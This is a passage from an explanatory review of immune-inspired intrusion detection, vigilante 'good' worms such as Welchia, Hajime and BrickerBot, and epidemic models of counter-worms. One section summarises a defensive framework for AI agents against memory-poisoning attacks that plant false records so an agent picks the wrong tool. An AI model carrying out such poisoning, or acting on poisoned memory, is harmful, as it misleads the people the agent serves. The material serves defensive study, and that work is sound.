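A human operator had a day to confirm each alarm by email. If the operator did, the detector that raised it could become a long-lived memory detector, which reacted to a single match. If nobody replied, the system treated the alarm as false and destroyed the detector. The designers chose this default because false alarms were more common, and because otherwise an attacker could send messages that marked a real attack as harmless. The drawback was that if an operator ignored a genuine alarm, the system destroyed the detector that had raised it.

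The researchers trained the system on 43 days of traffic and measured false alarms over the next seven days. Without the extra safeguards, it produced 74 false alarms a day. The ten-match threshold reduced this to 8, and the human check to 4, assuming the operator correctly ignored every false alarm. The system detected all eight test intrusions, seven of them recorded from real incidents and one simulated. Without the rearranged bits, it detected seven.

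These are good results for a small network, but the researchers had made the task easier. Before training, they removed traffic from sources such as web servers, which constantly contact new computers and so have no stable pattern of normal connections. That left 1.5 million of the original 2.3 million connections. The system also took no action against intruders beyond showing an operator where to look.

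### Scaling, shifting self and danger

Kim and Bentley had less success with a larger problem. In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, they applied negative selection to real network traffic and found a "severe scaling problem". They recommended using it to filter out bad detectors produced by another method, rather than to generate good ones.

In 2005 Thomas Stibor and his colleagues made a broader case against the method. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, in *On the appropriateness of negative selection defined over hamming shape-space*, concluded from theory and experiments that researchers had copied the biology too naively and that negative selection was not appropriate for detecting network intrusions. ("Hamming shape-space" here means strings of symbols, as in Forrest's method.)

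The difficulty follows from the 1994 formulas. If *r* is small, each detector covers many strings, but almost every random candidate also matches self. Raising *r* lets more candidates survive, but each extra bit roughly halves the number of strings a detector covers, so about twice as many detectors are needed. Researchers had found better ways to generate detectors than trial and error, but according to the argument summarised in the review *Going back to our roots*, the running time of every proposed method grew exponentially with *r*.

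Variants that represented data as real numbers still had problems. *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008) reports that one version with detectors of different sizes reached a detection rate of at most 2.6% on data with many dimensions. In comparisons described in *Going back to our roots*, a one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical method that learns the boundary of normal data directly, did as well or better. This result is a serious objection because describing self is often easier than covering everything outside it.

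The other persistent problem is that self, the system's normal activity, changes. The review *Artificial Immune Systems* (2010) notes that basic negative selection learns its definition of normal once and never updates it, which can produce enough false alarms to cripple a system. It concludes that the method suits only small problems where normal activity is limited and unlikely to change. Hofmeyr and Forrest had partly addressed this by continually replacing detectors, but their filtered traffic from 50 computers was still close to the small, stable kind of problem the review describes. With continual replacement, an intruder that is active often enough can also cause the system to delete the new detectors that would have recognised it.

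Some researchers replied that they had been copying the wrong theory of immunity. The immunologist Polly Matzinger had proposed in 1994 that the immune system responds mainly to signs of damage, such as substances released by dying cells, and much less to foreignness itself. This danger theory would explain why the body tolerates food and harmless bacteria. The equivalent in a computer would be to ignore an unfamiliar program until something also goes wrong, such as a burst of network errors or an unexplained rise in load. The dendritic cell algorithm, named after the immune cells that signal damage, looks for programs that are active when such problems occur.

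Danger theory fits Kephart's view that the real task is to separate harmful software from harmless software. It should also reduce false alarms, because new software doesn't trigger an alarm unless it causes trouble. But somebody has to choose which signals count as damage, and a heavy but legitimate job can produce many of the same signals. The approach can also miss a worm that copies itself slowly and does nothing else, because the worm may cause no measurable damage until it has spread widely.

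### An immune system for AI agents

In *Agent-Native Immune System*, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026) apply the analogy to AI agents. They address attacks that training a model to behave well does not prevent, such as planting false records in an agent's memory so that it chooses the wrong tool. They call these attacks "agent viruses", a term that can cover any harmful content that alters an agent's state, even if it does not copy itself.

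The design has six layers. The lowest uses hardware to prove an agent's identity, and the next isolates risky operations before the model processes them. The third applies fast rules and checks, and the fourth creates new defenses, or "vaccines", for unfamiliar attacks. The top two audit communication between agents and share vaccines among them. A vaccine may be an ordinary rule, such as a list of permitted tools. It may also alter the model's internal processing, using a small set of additional weights or a steering vector, which shifts the model's activations in a chosen direction.

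Three components produce the vaccines. The first searches the agent's records for signs of attack and proposes changes, the second tests the proposals, and the third writes and installs the code for those that pass. The second uses a "Thymus Simulator" to run each candidate against a collection of harmless agent behaviour. It rejects candidates that block more than a set share of that behaviour, typically 1% to 5%, or that make the agent's reasoning noticeably less consistent with its goal.

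This is negative selection, except that the candidates come from observed attacks rather than random generation. They therefore do not have to cover everything outside self, and the scaling argument against Forrest's method does not directly apply. Shifting self is still a problem because, although the collection of harmless behaviour grows with the agent's history, a vaccine can pass every test and still block a legitimate task the agent has never done before.

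Vaccine sharing resembles the kill signal. Each message describes the threat and the defense, and carries an expiry date and a hardware-backed signature that the recipient checks before loading the vaccine. The signature addresses forged messages and the expiry date addresses outdated cures, both weaknesses in Kephart's sketch. But a genuine agent can still sign and send a bad vaccine. In the paper's equations, susceptible agents become vaccinated at a rate that depends on how many agents are already vaccinated, so the vaccine spreads by contact. It reaches only agents that take part in the scheme, and a rogue agent running elsewhere would have no reason to join.

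Shen and colleagues describe their design as a conceptual framework and report no test of it. They have yet to run large-scale experiments on how often the vaccines block legitimate actions, how quickly the system responds or how soon attackers find a way around it. They also warn that checking every step of an agent's reasoning may be too slow for real-time use.

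## Worms released to clean strangers' machines, 2001–2017

Bontchev would have let a cleaning worm in only by invitation. From 2001 several programmers wrote ones that came uninvited.

### Cheese, Code Green and CRClean

Cheese spread among Linux computers in May 2001. An earlier worm, Lion, had left the machines it captured with a backdoor that gave full control to anyone who connected. The Register's *'Friendly' Cheese worm reveals many compromised boxes* describes how Cheese scanned the internet for this backdoor and entered through it. It then edited a configuration file to delete every line that launched a command shell, shut down all running shells, and used the machine to search for others with the backdoor. *Cheese Worm* (Lee, 2001) reproduces a note from the code in which the worm's author claimed to have written it "to try and do some good".

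Because Cheese came in through a backdoor that another worm had left, it stayed off healthy machines, which most good worms can't do. But it killed shells indiscriminately, including any that a legitimate user had open, and it did not repair the hole that had let the first worm in. Kaspersky's *Net Worm.Linux.cheese* reports that it also read only the older of two configuration files, so it missed backdoors in the newer one. The same entry says that Ramen, rather than Lion, was usually the worm that had left the backdoor.

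Cheese also behaved like malicious software, ignoring the signals that normally halt a program and running under the name of a web server. eWeek's *Crackers* objected to the disguise and argued that unauthorized code has no place on other people's servers, even if it is meant to help. Kevin Houle of CERT/CC, a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Register that Cheese was perhaps the first worm to automate the use of machines that someone had already broken into, and that a small change would make it very destructive.

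The next two designs were responses to Code Red, a worm that infected hundreds of thousands of Microsoft web servers in the summer of 2001. A successor, Code Red II, left a backdoor on the servers it infected. In early August a member of a security mailing list suggested setting up decoy machines that would connect back to any infected server that attacked them, patch it and restart it. McCauley (2001) replied with the general principle "If it's not yours, don't touch" in *RE: disinfection tool*.

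On 1 September two programmers posted code that, unlike the decoys, could copy itself. Code Green, by someone using the name Herbert HexXer, searched the internet for vulnerable servers, removed Code Red and installed Microsoft's patch. Markus Kern's CRClean instead waited until a machine infected with Code Red II attacked it, then entered that machine through the same hole, removed the worm and installed itself to wait for the next attack.

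Because of this passive design, CRClean adds no scanning traffic of its own and hardly ever picks the wrong target, since an attack shows that the attacking machine is infected. But it can spread only as fast as infected machines attack its copies. An infected server that never attacks a CRClean copy stays infected, and as infections become rarer, so do the attacks that would lead CRClean to the remaining ones. It also still breaks into other people's computers, though only those already attacking someone.

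Neither program seems to have spread. According to LinuxSecurity's *Automatic patching*, HexXer left Code Green for readers to assemble and disclaimed responsibility for any damage, while Kern deliberately broke CRClean before posting it. *White worms don't work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) also lists Code Green as written, while listing other worms as released. LinuxSecurity read both programs as an ultimatum to administrators to patch their systems or have someone else find a way to do it.

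### How Welchia worked

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a serious hole in Windows and published a patch. Ten days later a researcher posted a working exploit, and on 11 August someone released Blaster, a worm that copied the exploit's code. The number of infections doubled about every nine minutes in the first few hours, and within a week Blaster had infected more than 100,000 computers. Its author had also programmed it to flood a Microsoft update site with traffic to help block the distribution of patches.

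Four days into the Blaster outbreak, Daniel Rudolph suggested on the Full Disclosure mailing list that someone could write a worm using the same exploit. It would remove Blaster, install the patch or at least tell the user to install it, and then spread like any other worm. Schmehl (2003), an information security officer at the University of Texas at Dallas, replied that he would then have to explain to users that some worms are bad and others good.

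Three days later, such a worm was spreading. Symantec called it Welchia, other companies called it Nachi, and some early reports described it as a new variant of Blaster. No evidence connects it to Rudolph's post, and the idea was obvious by then.

Griffith (2004) analyzed the Welchia worm in *Nachi to the Rescue?*. When a copy started on a new machine, it first checked whether Welchia was already there and quit if so. Otherwise it installed itself, stopped Blaster if it was running and deleted Blaster's file. It then checked the computer's clock and removed itself if the year was 2004 or later. If the machine lacked the patch, Welchia downloaded it from Microsoft's site, installed it and restarted the computer without the user's permission to apply it. It then searched for other computers by sending pings, short messages that test whether a machine is using a given address, and tried to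 break into any that replied.

Welchia infected any vulnerable machine that responded to it, whether or not the machine had Blaster. It could also enter through a hole in Microsoft's web server software. *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) reports a warning from Vincent Weafer of Symantec that a server could catch Welchia this way even if its owner had patched it against Blaster. The worm downloaded a patch only for the hole Blaster used, so a server it entered through the web server hole remained open to anyone else who knew about that hole.

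The expiry date was the most responsible part of the design, but it relied on each computer's clock being right. It also left the worm more than four months to run, and the author had no way to send a stop command if it caused trouble sooner. In a message in the code, the author mentioned a wife and baby, said the worm would remove itself in 2004, and apologised to someone named Zhongli.

### What it did to networks

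Welchia did most of its damage by searching for machines to clean. Blaster had scanned slowly with ordinary connection attempts, but Welchia sent pings at a high rate. Weaver and Ellis blame a faulty scanner for the resulting congestion. Every machine Welchia cleaned joined the search, so the load grew as the cleaning went on. The pings could crowd out normal traffic inside large organisations. Weafer said that some companies had lost access to critical network resources and that the worm was hindering administrators who were still cleaning up after Blaster. Removing Welchia meant going from desk to desk. Symantec raised its threat rating from 2 to 4 out of 5.

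The best-documented case is the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, a very large network that the contractor EDS ran for the US Navy. Its antivirus software had protected it from Blaster but could not detect Welchia, a new worm, when it struck at 3:05 p.m. on Monday 18 August. Symantec had no signature ready until that night, and by the time EDS could install it, Welchia was on thousands of machines.

Microsoft's patch would have kept Welchia off the Navy's network, but the Navy had not yet installed it. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* reports that the Navy had spent a month testing the patch, because earlier patches had caused problems, and was about to roll it out the week the worm hit. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, said he would have rushed the patch out had he known.

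Reports differ on how much of the network Welchia disrupted. Route Fifty says that the worm nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs. The network had 96,815 users at the time, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm*, so about half may have been affected. Nicholas Weaver (2003), a worm researcher then at Berkeley, relayed a press report that three quarters of the network was unusable. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* called the incident the network's first serious shutdown.

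In August 2003 IT World Canada carried a Navy statement that earlier reports of the network being taken offline were inaccurate. It also carried an EDS spokesman's description of intermittent delays in outside email and in reaching some shared drives. EDS had reason to play the incident down, since it held a contract worth billions of dollars and had recently called the network the most secure in government. Christopher also denied a shutdown, but said that Welchia had saturated the network in an unintentional denial-of-service attack, so that ordinary traffic could not get through. The two accounts are mostly compatible. Desktops kept working and nobody switched off the network, but for a day or two many people could barely use it. The classified network was not affected.

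Welchia and the Navy's own fix both installed a patch automatically and rebooted users' PCs, but only the Navy warned people. A recorded message at the help desk told users to expect the installation and reboot, and to save more often because they might lose work in progress.

Welchia also disrupted Air Canada's reservations call centre and airport check-in, delaying flights. In September it reached the State Department, and consulates could not issue visas for several hours because the system that checks applicants against lists of suspected criminals and terrorists was down. The Department of Veterans Affairs had handled Blaster without much difficulty, but its network could not carry the load from Welchia. Diebold, which makes cash machines, said the worm had infected machines at two financial institutions.

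Nobody has a sound figure for the total cost. *Re: Benign Worms* (Kletnieks, 2005) quotes a network professional who said that year, without giving a source, that Welchia had cost carriers and their customers billions of dollars. Sallie McDonald, who oversaw the federal government's incident response centre, told Nextgov in August, before the visa outage, that nothing significant had been damaged in federal systems.

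### How much of Blaster it removed

Welchia deleted Blaster from some computers, but the timing suggests that it contributed little to Blaster's decline. Sensors on a block of about 16 million unused internet addresses, where almost any traffic is suspect, recorded the outbreak from the start. Blaster's activity began to fall within eight hours of its release. It then halved roughly every 12 hours for about four days, as owners patched their machines or disconnected them and network operators blocked the worm's traffic. The steep part of the decline was therefore over by about 16 August, two days before Welchia appeared.

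When Welchia appeared, the sensors recorded more machines scanning, because both worms probed the same Windows service. The count then leveled off for several months. It can't cleanly separate the two worms, so Welchia may have been replacing Blaster on many machines without changing the total much, which would not have helped the network.

Microsoft's figures make the result look worse. In January 2004 the company released a removal tool and reported that it had helped clean 8 million infected computers that month, while the sensors had never detected more than about 106,000 in a day. If Microsoft's figure is even roughly right, millions of machines were still infected after Welchia had been circulating for more than four months.

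One reason may be that Blaster sometimes blocked later infections. Weaver and Ellis explain that its attack on Windows 2000 could leave the vulnerable service unable to accept another infection. Welchia could not then enter the machine by the same route, presumably until someone restarted it. Blaster's author probably did not intend this effect.

Patching could fail even after Welchia infected a machine. Griffith found that the worm carried download addresses for only the English, Korean, and simplified and traditional Chinese versions of the patch, so a German or Japanese copy of Windows would not get a suitable one. Welchia also ignored proxy settings. Many companies let their computers reach the web only through a proxy, an intermediate server, and on those networks the download would fail. The worm stayed on the machine and kept scanning anyway, so a company could suffer the flood of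 pings without getting any patches. Nobody appears to have counted how often this happened.

Blaster was still active months after Welchia expired. In August and September 2004, the same sensors picked up more than 200,000 addresses scanning for victims, spread over about 90,000 small networks. Nearly all of these addresses were new since the first outbreak, partly because internet providers reassign addresses, but the infection had also moved to different networks. Jose Nazario, who helped track the worm, told eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* in 2005 that the infected machines kept changing as people cleaned or switched off the old ones. Welchia could not patch computers that first came online after it expired.

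### The verdict on Welchia

The argument began the day the worm appeared, when David Meltzer posted *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), a reading list on earlier good worms, and predicted another debate about how bad they were. The list included an April eWeek column titled "Up With Good Worms" and a May reply, "Good Worms Not Mature", by Martha Stansell-Gamm, who headed the Justice Department's computer crime section.

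Weaver answered the same afternoon that such worms were blatantly illegal and also had a practical problem. Defenders have to write, test and release a good worm after the bad one is out, he argued, and by then a competent bad worm has spread everywhere and done whatever it was built to do. If defenders are ready earlier, automatic updates can deliver the patch without a worm. Three days later, he called the news from the Navy the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

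In 2006, Weaver and Ellis concluded that white worms, their term for good worms, always pose an unacceptable risk because nobody can put a limit on the damage a mistake might do. They imagined a worm confined to one company's range of internal addresses. Many organisations use the same internal ranges, so an infected laptop could carry the worm to another office, where the local machines would also fall within its permitted range. An error in a worm's target list spreads with every copy, unlike an error in an ordinary scanner's list, which affects only the machines it names.

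They also doubted that Welchia was ever benevolent. They said it opened a backdoor, and that it patched machines mainly to avoid infecting them twice and to remove a competitor that made them unstable. This may be too harsh. The backdoor they meant may be a component Griffith describes, which listened for connections from newly infected machines as part of how the worm spread. The January expiry date is also hard to explain if the author wanted to keep control of the machines. But an administrator who found Welchia on a server could not know any of this, and had to treat the machine as compromised.

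Weaver and Ellis recommended patch management instead, in which a resident agent on each computer installs the updates that an administrator sends. It can be faster than a worm because it doesn't have to search for computers. That makes it the better choice for a company or a navy, but not necessarily for home computers, which were many of the machines Blaster infected.

The best defence of Welchia at the time was that it exposed neglect, though the people who drew that lesson weren't defending the worm. Bruce Brody, who ran information security at Veterans Affairs, told Nextgov that the incident had shown his department's patch management to be "horrendous" and that its leaders now wanted it fixed within a year. Christopher regretted not installing the patch two days earlier. But a security drill would have taught them much the same thing, and the owners of neglected home computers, who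 most needed the lesson, were the least likely to notice a worm that worked quietly and restarted the machine once.

A second version, Nachi-B, began circulating in February 2004, after the original's expiry date. According to Ullrich's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*, it could enter a computer in four ways, up from two. It patched Blaster's hole on some versions of Windows and deleted files left by MyDoom, an email worm from a few weeks earlier. About 70,000 additional machines were soon scanning for others to infect. Nachi-B also replaced pages on Japanese-language web servers with a political text about Japan's wartime history.

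### Wifatch and Hajime

Over the following decade, automatic updates became normal on home computers, and the neglected machines on the internet were increasingly routers, security cameras and video recorders. Many accepted remote logins from anywhere, had the same password on every unit, and never received an update. Patch management didn't work for these devices because the manufacturer often had no way to deliver a patch and the owner didn't know one was needed.

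Linux.Wifatch, which a researcher found on a home router in late 2014, entered devices mostly by trying weak and standard passwords. It then shut down the remote login service it had used and left the owner a message to change the password or update the firmware. It also removed other malware, and the devices it occupied shared updates about new threats. It scheduled a weekly restart on one maker's video recorders, perhaps because it had no better way to defend them. Symantec, which published an analysis in October 2015, estimated that Wifatch was on tens of thousands of devices.

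Its creators, who called themselves the White Team, then released most of the source code. They had built in a way to send commands to the devices and protected it with digital signatures so that nobody else could use it. This met one of Bontchev's conditions, but not the one requiring an invitation. When asked whether owners should trust them, they said of course not, and that owners should secure their devices.

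Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, exploited the same weakness by trying a short list of standard passwords. At its peak it held about 600,000 devices, which its operators used to flood other people's servers with traffic. In October, one such attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other services hard to reach for much of a day. Mirai also closed the login services on captured devices to keep rivals out, so criminals and vigilantes were by now making some of the same changes to the same machines.

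Hajime appeared that same October. It tried nearly the same passwords as Mirai, then blocked the network ports through which Mirai and similar worms got in. Every ten minutes or so it displayed a signed message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". Instructions passed from device to device over a public file-sharing network, so there was no central command server to seize. Each device checked the author's signature before following them.

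Researchers at Rapidity Networks discovered the worm, published a list of its bugs, and named it Hajime, Japanese for "beginning" (Mirai means "future"). The worm's author fixed the bugs and adopted the name. Nobody found any code in Hajime for attacking websites, but its author could have sent some to every infected device at any time. The devices' owners therefore relied on the author to mean well and not to lose the signing key.

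Estimates of Hajime's size vary widely. In April 2017, Symantec estimated tens of thousands of devices, while Kaspersky counted almost 300,000. Researchers who later mapped its network over a longer period found about 40,000 devices at most times and a peak of about 95,000 after it gained a new way to infect devices. These figures don't show a trend, because the methods differ and the population changes from day to day.

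One reason for the constant change is that a restart undid much of Hajime's work. A typical device of this kind keeps its firmware and factory settings in permanent storage and copies what it needs into working memory when it starts. Hajime and its blocks on the network ports existed only in working memory, so they vanished when the device lost power. The device then restarted with its old password and an open login service.

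Mirai also ran only in memory, so a restart removed it. The first worm to find the device could then infect it, often within minutes. A permanent repair would have required changing the stored password or installing new firmware, and a mistake could lock out the owner or make the device unusable. The cautiously designed worms mostly did not attempt such repairs, so they had to keep reinfecting the same devices.

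### BrickerBot

BrickerBot's changes to a device survived a restart. The security company Radware first recorded it in March 2017, when a decoy device logged 1,895 attacks in four days. BrickerBot logged in with standard passwords, as Mirai did, but then overwrote the device's storage and cut its connection to the internet. Reinstalling the firmware restored some devices, but others remained useless, or "bricked".

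BrickerBot hunted infected devices but was not a worm, because it did not copy itself onto the devices it destroyed. In its later form, according to Radware, it resembled CRClean. Machines under its author's control waited for infected devices to attack them and then struck back, so a clean device was in little danger even if its password was weak. But the destroyed devices, such as cheap cameras, belonged to people who had done nothing wrong, and most of them had no idea that their devices were attacking anyone.

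Janit0r, the program's pseudonymous author, explained his reasons to the news site Bleeping Computer in April 2017. He had expected the attacks of 2016 to force manufacturers to act, but after some months he decided that ordinary measures would not solve the problem quickly enough. He called the project "Internet Chemotherapy" because chemotherapy is too harsh to give a healthy patient. He said that the program tried to secure a device first and destroyed it only if that failed. A destroyed device could not attack anyone, and he hoped that a stream of returns would give manufacturers a reason to improve.

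In April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a small telephone company in California, lost their internet and telephone service when their modems failed, and they had to queue for replacements. In July, about 60,000 modems stopped working at state-owned providers in India. Janit0r claimed responsibility in both cases. He wanted the companies that had deployed the insecure equipment to bear the cost, and they presumably paid part of it, but their customers went without a connection in the meantime.

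In April 2017 he claimed to have destroyed more than 2 million devices, and when he announced his retirement that December, he claimed more than 10 million. Nobody could check either number, because a bricked device looks the same from the network as an unplugged one.

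## Mathematical models of one worm chasing another

Weaver had objected that a good worm comes too late. A few equations show how late it can arrive and still help, and how heavily this depends on whether it can get into machines the bad worm has already infected.

### The simplest model

Suppose all the machines on a network have the same security hole, and both worms look for machines at random. Let *S* be the share of machines that are still vulnerable, *I* the share infected with the bad worm, and *C* the share that the good worm holds (*C* for counter-replicator). Each copy of either worm reaches *b* machines per unit of time. The bad worm captures any vulnerable machine it reaches. The good worm captures vulnerable and infected machines alike, then closes the hole so that the bad worm cannot return. The shares then change as follows:

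d*S*/d*t* = −*bS*(*I* + *C*)

d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(*S* − *C*)

d*C*/d*t* = *bC*(*S* + *I*)

The three shares add up to 1, so *I* + *C* equals 1 − *S*, and *S* + *I* equals 1 − *C*. Substituting these into the first and third equations gives

d*S*/d*t* = −*bS*(1 − *S*) and d*C*/d*t* = *bC*(1 − *C*)

Both are logistic equations, whose solutions are S-shaped curves. The good worm's share grows exponentially at first and levels off as it runs out of machines to take, while the vulnerable share falls along a similar curve. If the starting shares are *S*₀ and *C*₀, and *A* = *S*₀/(1 − *S*₀) and *B* = *C*₀/(1 − *C*₀), then

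*S* = *A* / (*A* + *e*ᵇᵗ) and *C* = *Be*ᵇᵗ / (1 + *Be*ᵇᵗ)

The infected share is whatever remains, *I* = 1 − *S* − *C*. It grows while *S* is larger than *C* and shrinks afterwards, so it peaks when the two are equal. At that moment *e*ᵇᵗ = √(*A*/*B*), and the infected share is

*I*ₘₐₓ = (1 − √(*AB*)) / (1 + √(*AB*))

### A late release and an early one

Suppose 1% of machines are infected when a defender releases the good worm on one machine in a million. Then *A* is about 99, *B* is about 0.000001 and √(*AB*) is about 0.01, so infection peaks at 98%, about 13 doubling times after the release. A doubling time is how long either worm takes to double while still rare.

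If the defender instead starts the good worm on 1% of machines, *A* is 49, *B* is about 0.0101 and √(*AB*) is about 0.70. Infection peaks at 17%, after about six doubling times. Roughly 31% of machines catch the bad worm at some point.

While both worms are rare, *AB* is close to *C*₀/(*C*₀ + *I*₀), the good worm's share of all copies. The peak therefore depends on the ratio between the two worms when the good worm is released, and hardly at all on how many machines each has infected. If each worm starts on a single machine, that ratio depends only on how much later the good worm is released.

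| Infected machines per copy of the good worm at release | Delay in doubling times, if each worm starts on one machine | Peak infection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 17% |
| 8 | 3 | 50% |
| 32 | 5 | 70% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 13 | 98% |

Blaster initially doubled every nine minutes. At that rate, a 27-minute delay would raise the peak from 17% to 50%, and a 90-minute one to 94%. Welchia appeared a week after Blaster, a much longer delay than either of these.

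A larger seed can make up for a delay, but it is hard to arrange. On a network of 10 million machines, a 1% seed would be 100,000 machines. A defender could get much the same effect from its own servers, but only if together they searched as fast as 100,000 infected machines.

The good worm eventually takes every machine in both cases, because it can capture infected machines and never loses one. But a late release gives the bad worm time to do damage. In the first case, the bad worm holds more than half the network for about 13 doubling times, or two hours at Blaster's early speed, which is long enough to steal data or flood a website.

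### Why the scanning gets no lighter

Both worms scan for new machines, so the load on the network depends on *I* + *C*, which equals 1 − *S*. Both worms affect the equation for *S* in the same way. If each copy scans at the same rate, the good worm changes which program is scanning but doesn't reduce the number of machines that scan. In the second case, half the machines are scanning about one doubling time sooner than without the good worm.

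A good worm keeps scanning at its full rate after the last infection is gone, until it switches itself off. If it also scans faster than its target, as Welchia did, it puts more load on the network than the target does.

### Predators that copy themselves only after a kill

Toyoizumi and Kara (2002), in *Predators*, tried to limit the good worm's numbers by letting it multiply only when it found something to remove. They adapted the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for populations of predators and prey. If *x* is the number of infected machines and *y* the number of predators, then

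d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *axy* and d*y*/d*t* = *bxy*

Here *r* is the rate at which each copy of the bad worm produces new infections, and *a* is the rate at which one predator finds and removes one particular infection. The predators' multiplication rate, now written *b*, equals *a* times the average number of copies a predator makes after each infection it removes. Predators stop multiplying when the infections run out, but in these equations they never disappear.

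The number of infections falls only when there are more than *r*/*a* predators. In one example, *r* is 2 and *a* is 1/100, so the threshold is 200. Toyoizumi and Kara looked for the multiplication rate that would minimize the largest combined number of worms and predators. With 100 infections and one predator at the start, the best rate is 0.0086, or 0.86 copies per kill. At that rate, infections rise to about 1,100 before falling, and about 1,600 predators remain at the end. A much higher rate causes an outbreak of predators, and a much lower rate lets the bad worm spread widely.

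Their formula always gives a best rate below one copy per kill. It does not depend on the number of infected machines, which a defender rarely knows. If the defender can release more than *r*/*a* predators at the start, the best rate is zero. In the example, 201 predators that never copied themselves would be enough.

They then applied the model to Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001. With the same values of *r* and *a*, measured per hour, they calculated that predators could have kept the worldwide total of worms and predators to about 2,000.

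That result depends on a very generous value for *a*. The paper sets *a* much smaller than *r* because predators would have trouble finding infected machines, but *r* is the rate at which a worm copy infects any vulnerable machine, while *a* is the rate at which a predator finds a particular infected one. A Code Red copy made about two new infections an hour among some 359,000 vulnerable machines, so its chance of finding any particular one was about 2 in 359,000 per hour. A predator with *a* = 1/100 finds a particular infected machine about 1,800 times as fast. It might do better than random search by following the traffic that infected machines send out, but the paper gives no reason to expect an advantage of that size. If the predator searched only as well as Code Red, *r*/*a* would be about 359,000, and infection would not start to fall until there were as many predators as vulnerable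 machines.

### When the infected machine is locked

In all the calculations so far, the good worm can enter an infected machine. Weaver and Ellis doubted that it usually could, because attackers routinely close the hole they used. If the good worm can capture only vulnerable machines, the simple model becomes

d*I*/d*t* = *bIS* and d*C*/d*t* = *bCS*

Both worms now grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio between them never changes. If there are 30 infected machines for each copy of the good worm at release, the ratio will still be 30 to 1 when no vulnerable machines are left.

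Weaver and Ellis simulated this kind of race among 300,000 vulnerable machines, with each copy making 200 scans a second. They released the good worm from one machine when the bad worm had infected 30 machines, or 0.01% of the total. At a fixed ratio of 1 to 30, the good worm should end up with about one machine in 31, or 3.2%. In the median of 100 simulations, it saved less than 3%. Releasing it once the bad worm had infected 0.1% or more had a negligible effect, and even a good worm released at the same time as the bad one would save only half the machines on average. A faster good worm would do better, but Weaver and Ellis pointed out that attackers can use the same techniques to speed up their own worms.

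A counter-worm released when only 30 machines are infected would almost certainly have to be launched automatically. The best worm detectors that Weaver and Ellis knew of raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day, and each false alarm could have launched a counter-worm when there was no worm to fight.

The same ratio appears in a very different simulation. *White-Hat Worm to Fight Malware and Its Evaluation by Agent-Oriented Petri Nets* (Yamaguchi, 2020) models a grid of 25 connected devices using Petri nets, diagrams that represent a process as tokens moving between states. In the simulation, Hajime could protect a clean device but could not enter one that Mirai held. Mirai started on one device, and infected devices restarted after a delay. Without Hajime, Mirai held 92.7% of devices after 1,000 steps. When Hajime started on one, two or three devices, Mirai's share was 46.3%, 30.6%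 or 23.6%. These figures are close to a half, a third and a quarter of 92.7%, as expected if each starting copy has an equal chance of reaching a device first.

Defenders can save time by modifying a captured worm instead of writing a good one from scratch. In *WORM vs. WORM*, Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a way to turn a captured worm into an anti-worm that disinfects machines carrying the original. They simulated the method on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, a very fast worm from January 2003, and reported that it was effective but had important limitations.

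An anti-worm that enters a machine the same way as the original worm will fail wherever the original has blocked that route. According to Weaver and Ellis, Slammer blocked its own route, and so did Blaster on Windows 2000, so this problem affects two of the three worms in the test. They also note that an anti-Slammer released alongside Slammer would have disrupted networks just as much until it stopped spreading.

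### Worms with a limited life

Yamaguchi changed Hajime's design in two ways. His white-hat worm deletes itself after a fixed number of steps, which he calls its lifespan, and it has some chance of entering a device that Mirai has already infected. In his main test, Mirai started on 12 of the 25 devices and the white-hat worm on five, and infected devices restarted after seven steps. The table shows Mirai's average share of the devices after 1,000 steps.

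| Ability to enter devices that Mirai holds | Lifespan of 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 95.3% | 37.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A white-hat worm that can't enter Mirai's devices fails at every lifespan tested. One with some ability to enter them succeeds if it lives long enough, but a longer lifespan leaves more copies behind. With full ability to enter and a lifespan of five steps, the white-hat worm eliminates Mirai but still occupies about 70% of the devices at the end. Each copy deletes itself on time, but copies on neighbouring devices reinfect the device after it restarts. A grid of 36 devices gave similar results. Both grids are tiny, and a step does not correspond to any particular length of time.

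Yamaguchi's group also built working white-hat worms. In *Implementation of White-Hat Worms Using Mirai Source Code*, Yamamoto, Fukushima and Yamaguchi (2024) concluded that a white-hat worm had to be able to infect at least 80% of all devices, and hold them for at least 300 seconds, to eliminate the malicious botnet. Their worm eliminated the botnet after they tuned it.

Yamaguchi's *Botnet Defense System* describes a prototype with ten devices on a local network. The white-hat worms report to their own command server, which gives the defender a means of control that Welchia's author lacked. A 2025 version adds worms modelled on immune cells. "Phagocyte" worms stay on the network and remove bots. If they cannot enter an infected device, "antibody" worms go in first and alter it to let the phagocytes in. The antibody worms also need a way in. Weak passwords on the prototype's devices make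 this easy, but a real attacker could change the password.

*Dynamics of defensive and malicious worm co-propagation across networked systems* (Teixeira, Echegoyen and colleagues, 2026) models a defensive worm that gives owners a chance to patch their devices first. The worm enters a device, notifies the owner and lies dormant. If the owner patches the device, the worm deletes itself. If the owner does nothing for long enough, the worm becomes active, spreads for a limited time, patches the device and then deletes itself.

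Let *β* be the rate at which an active copy spreads, *μ* the rate at which active copies finish and delete themselves, *ε* the rate at which dormant copies wake, and *γ* the rate at which owners respond. On a network of vulnerable devices, each copy then leads on average to

*R*₀ = (*β*/*μ*) × *ε*/(*ε* + *γ*)

further infections. Suppose an active copy infects two other devices before it deletes itself. If it never waits for owners, *R*₀ is 2 and the worm ends up protecting about 80% of devices. If half the owners act before it wakes, *R*₀ falls to 1 and it dies out after reaching very few. So prompt owners protect their own devices but stop the worm from warning anyone else.

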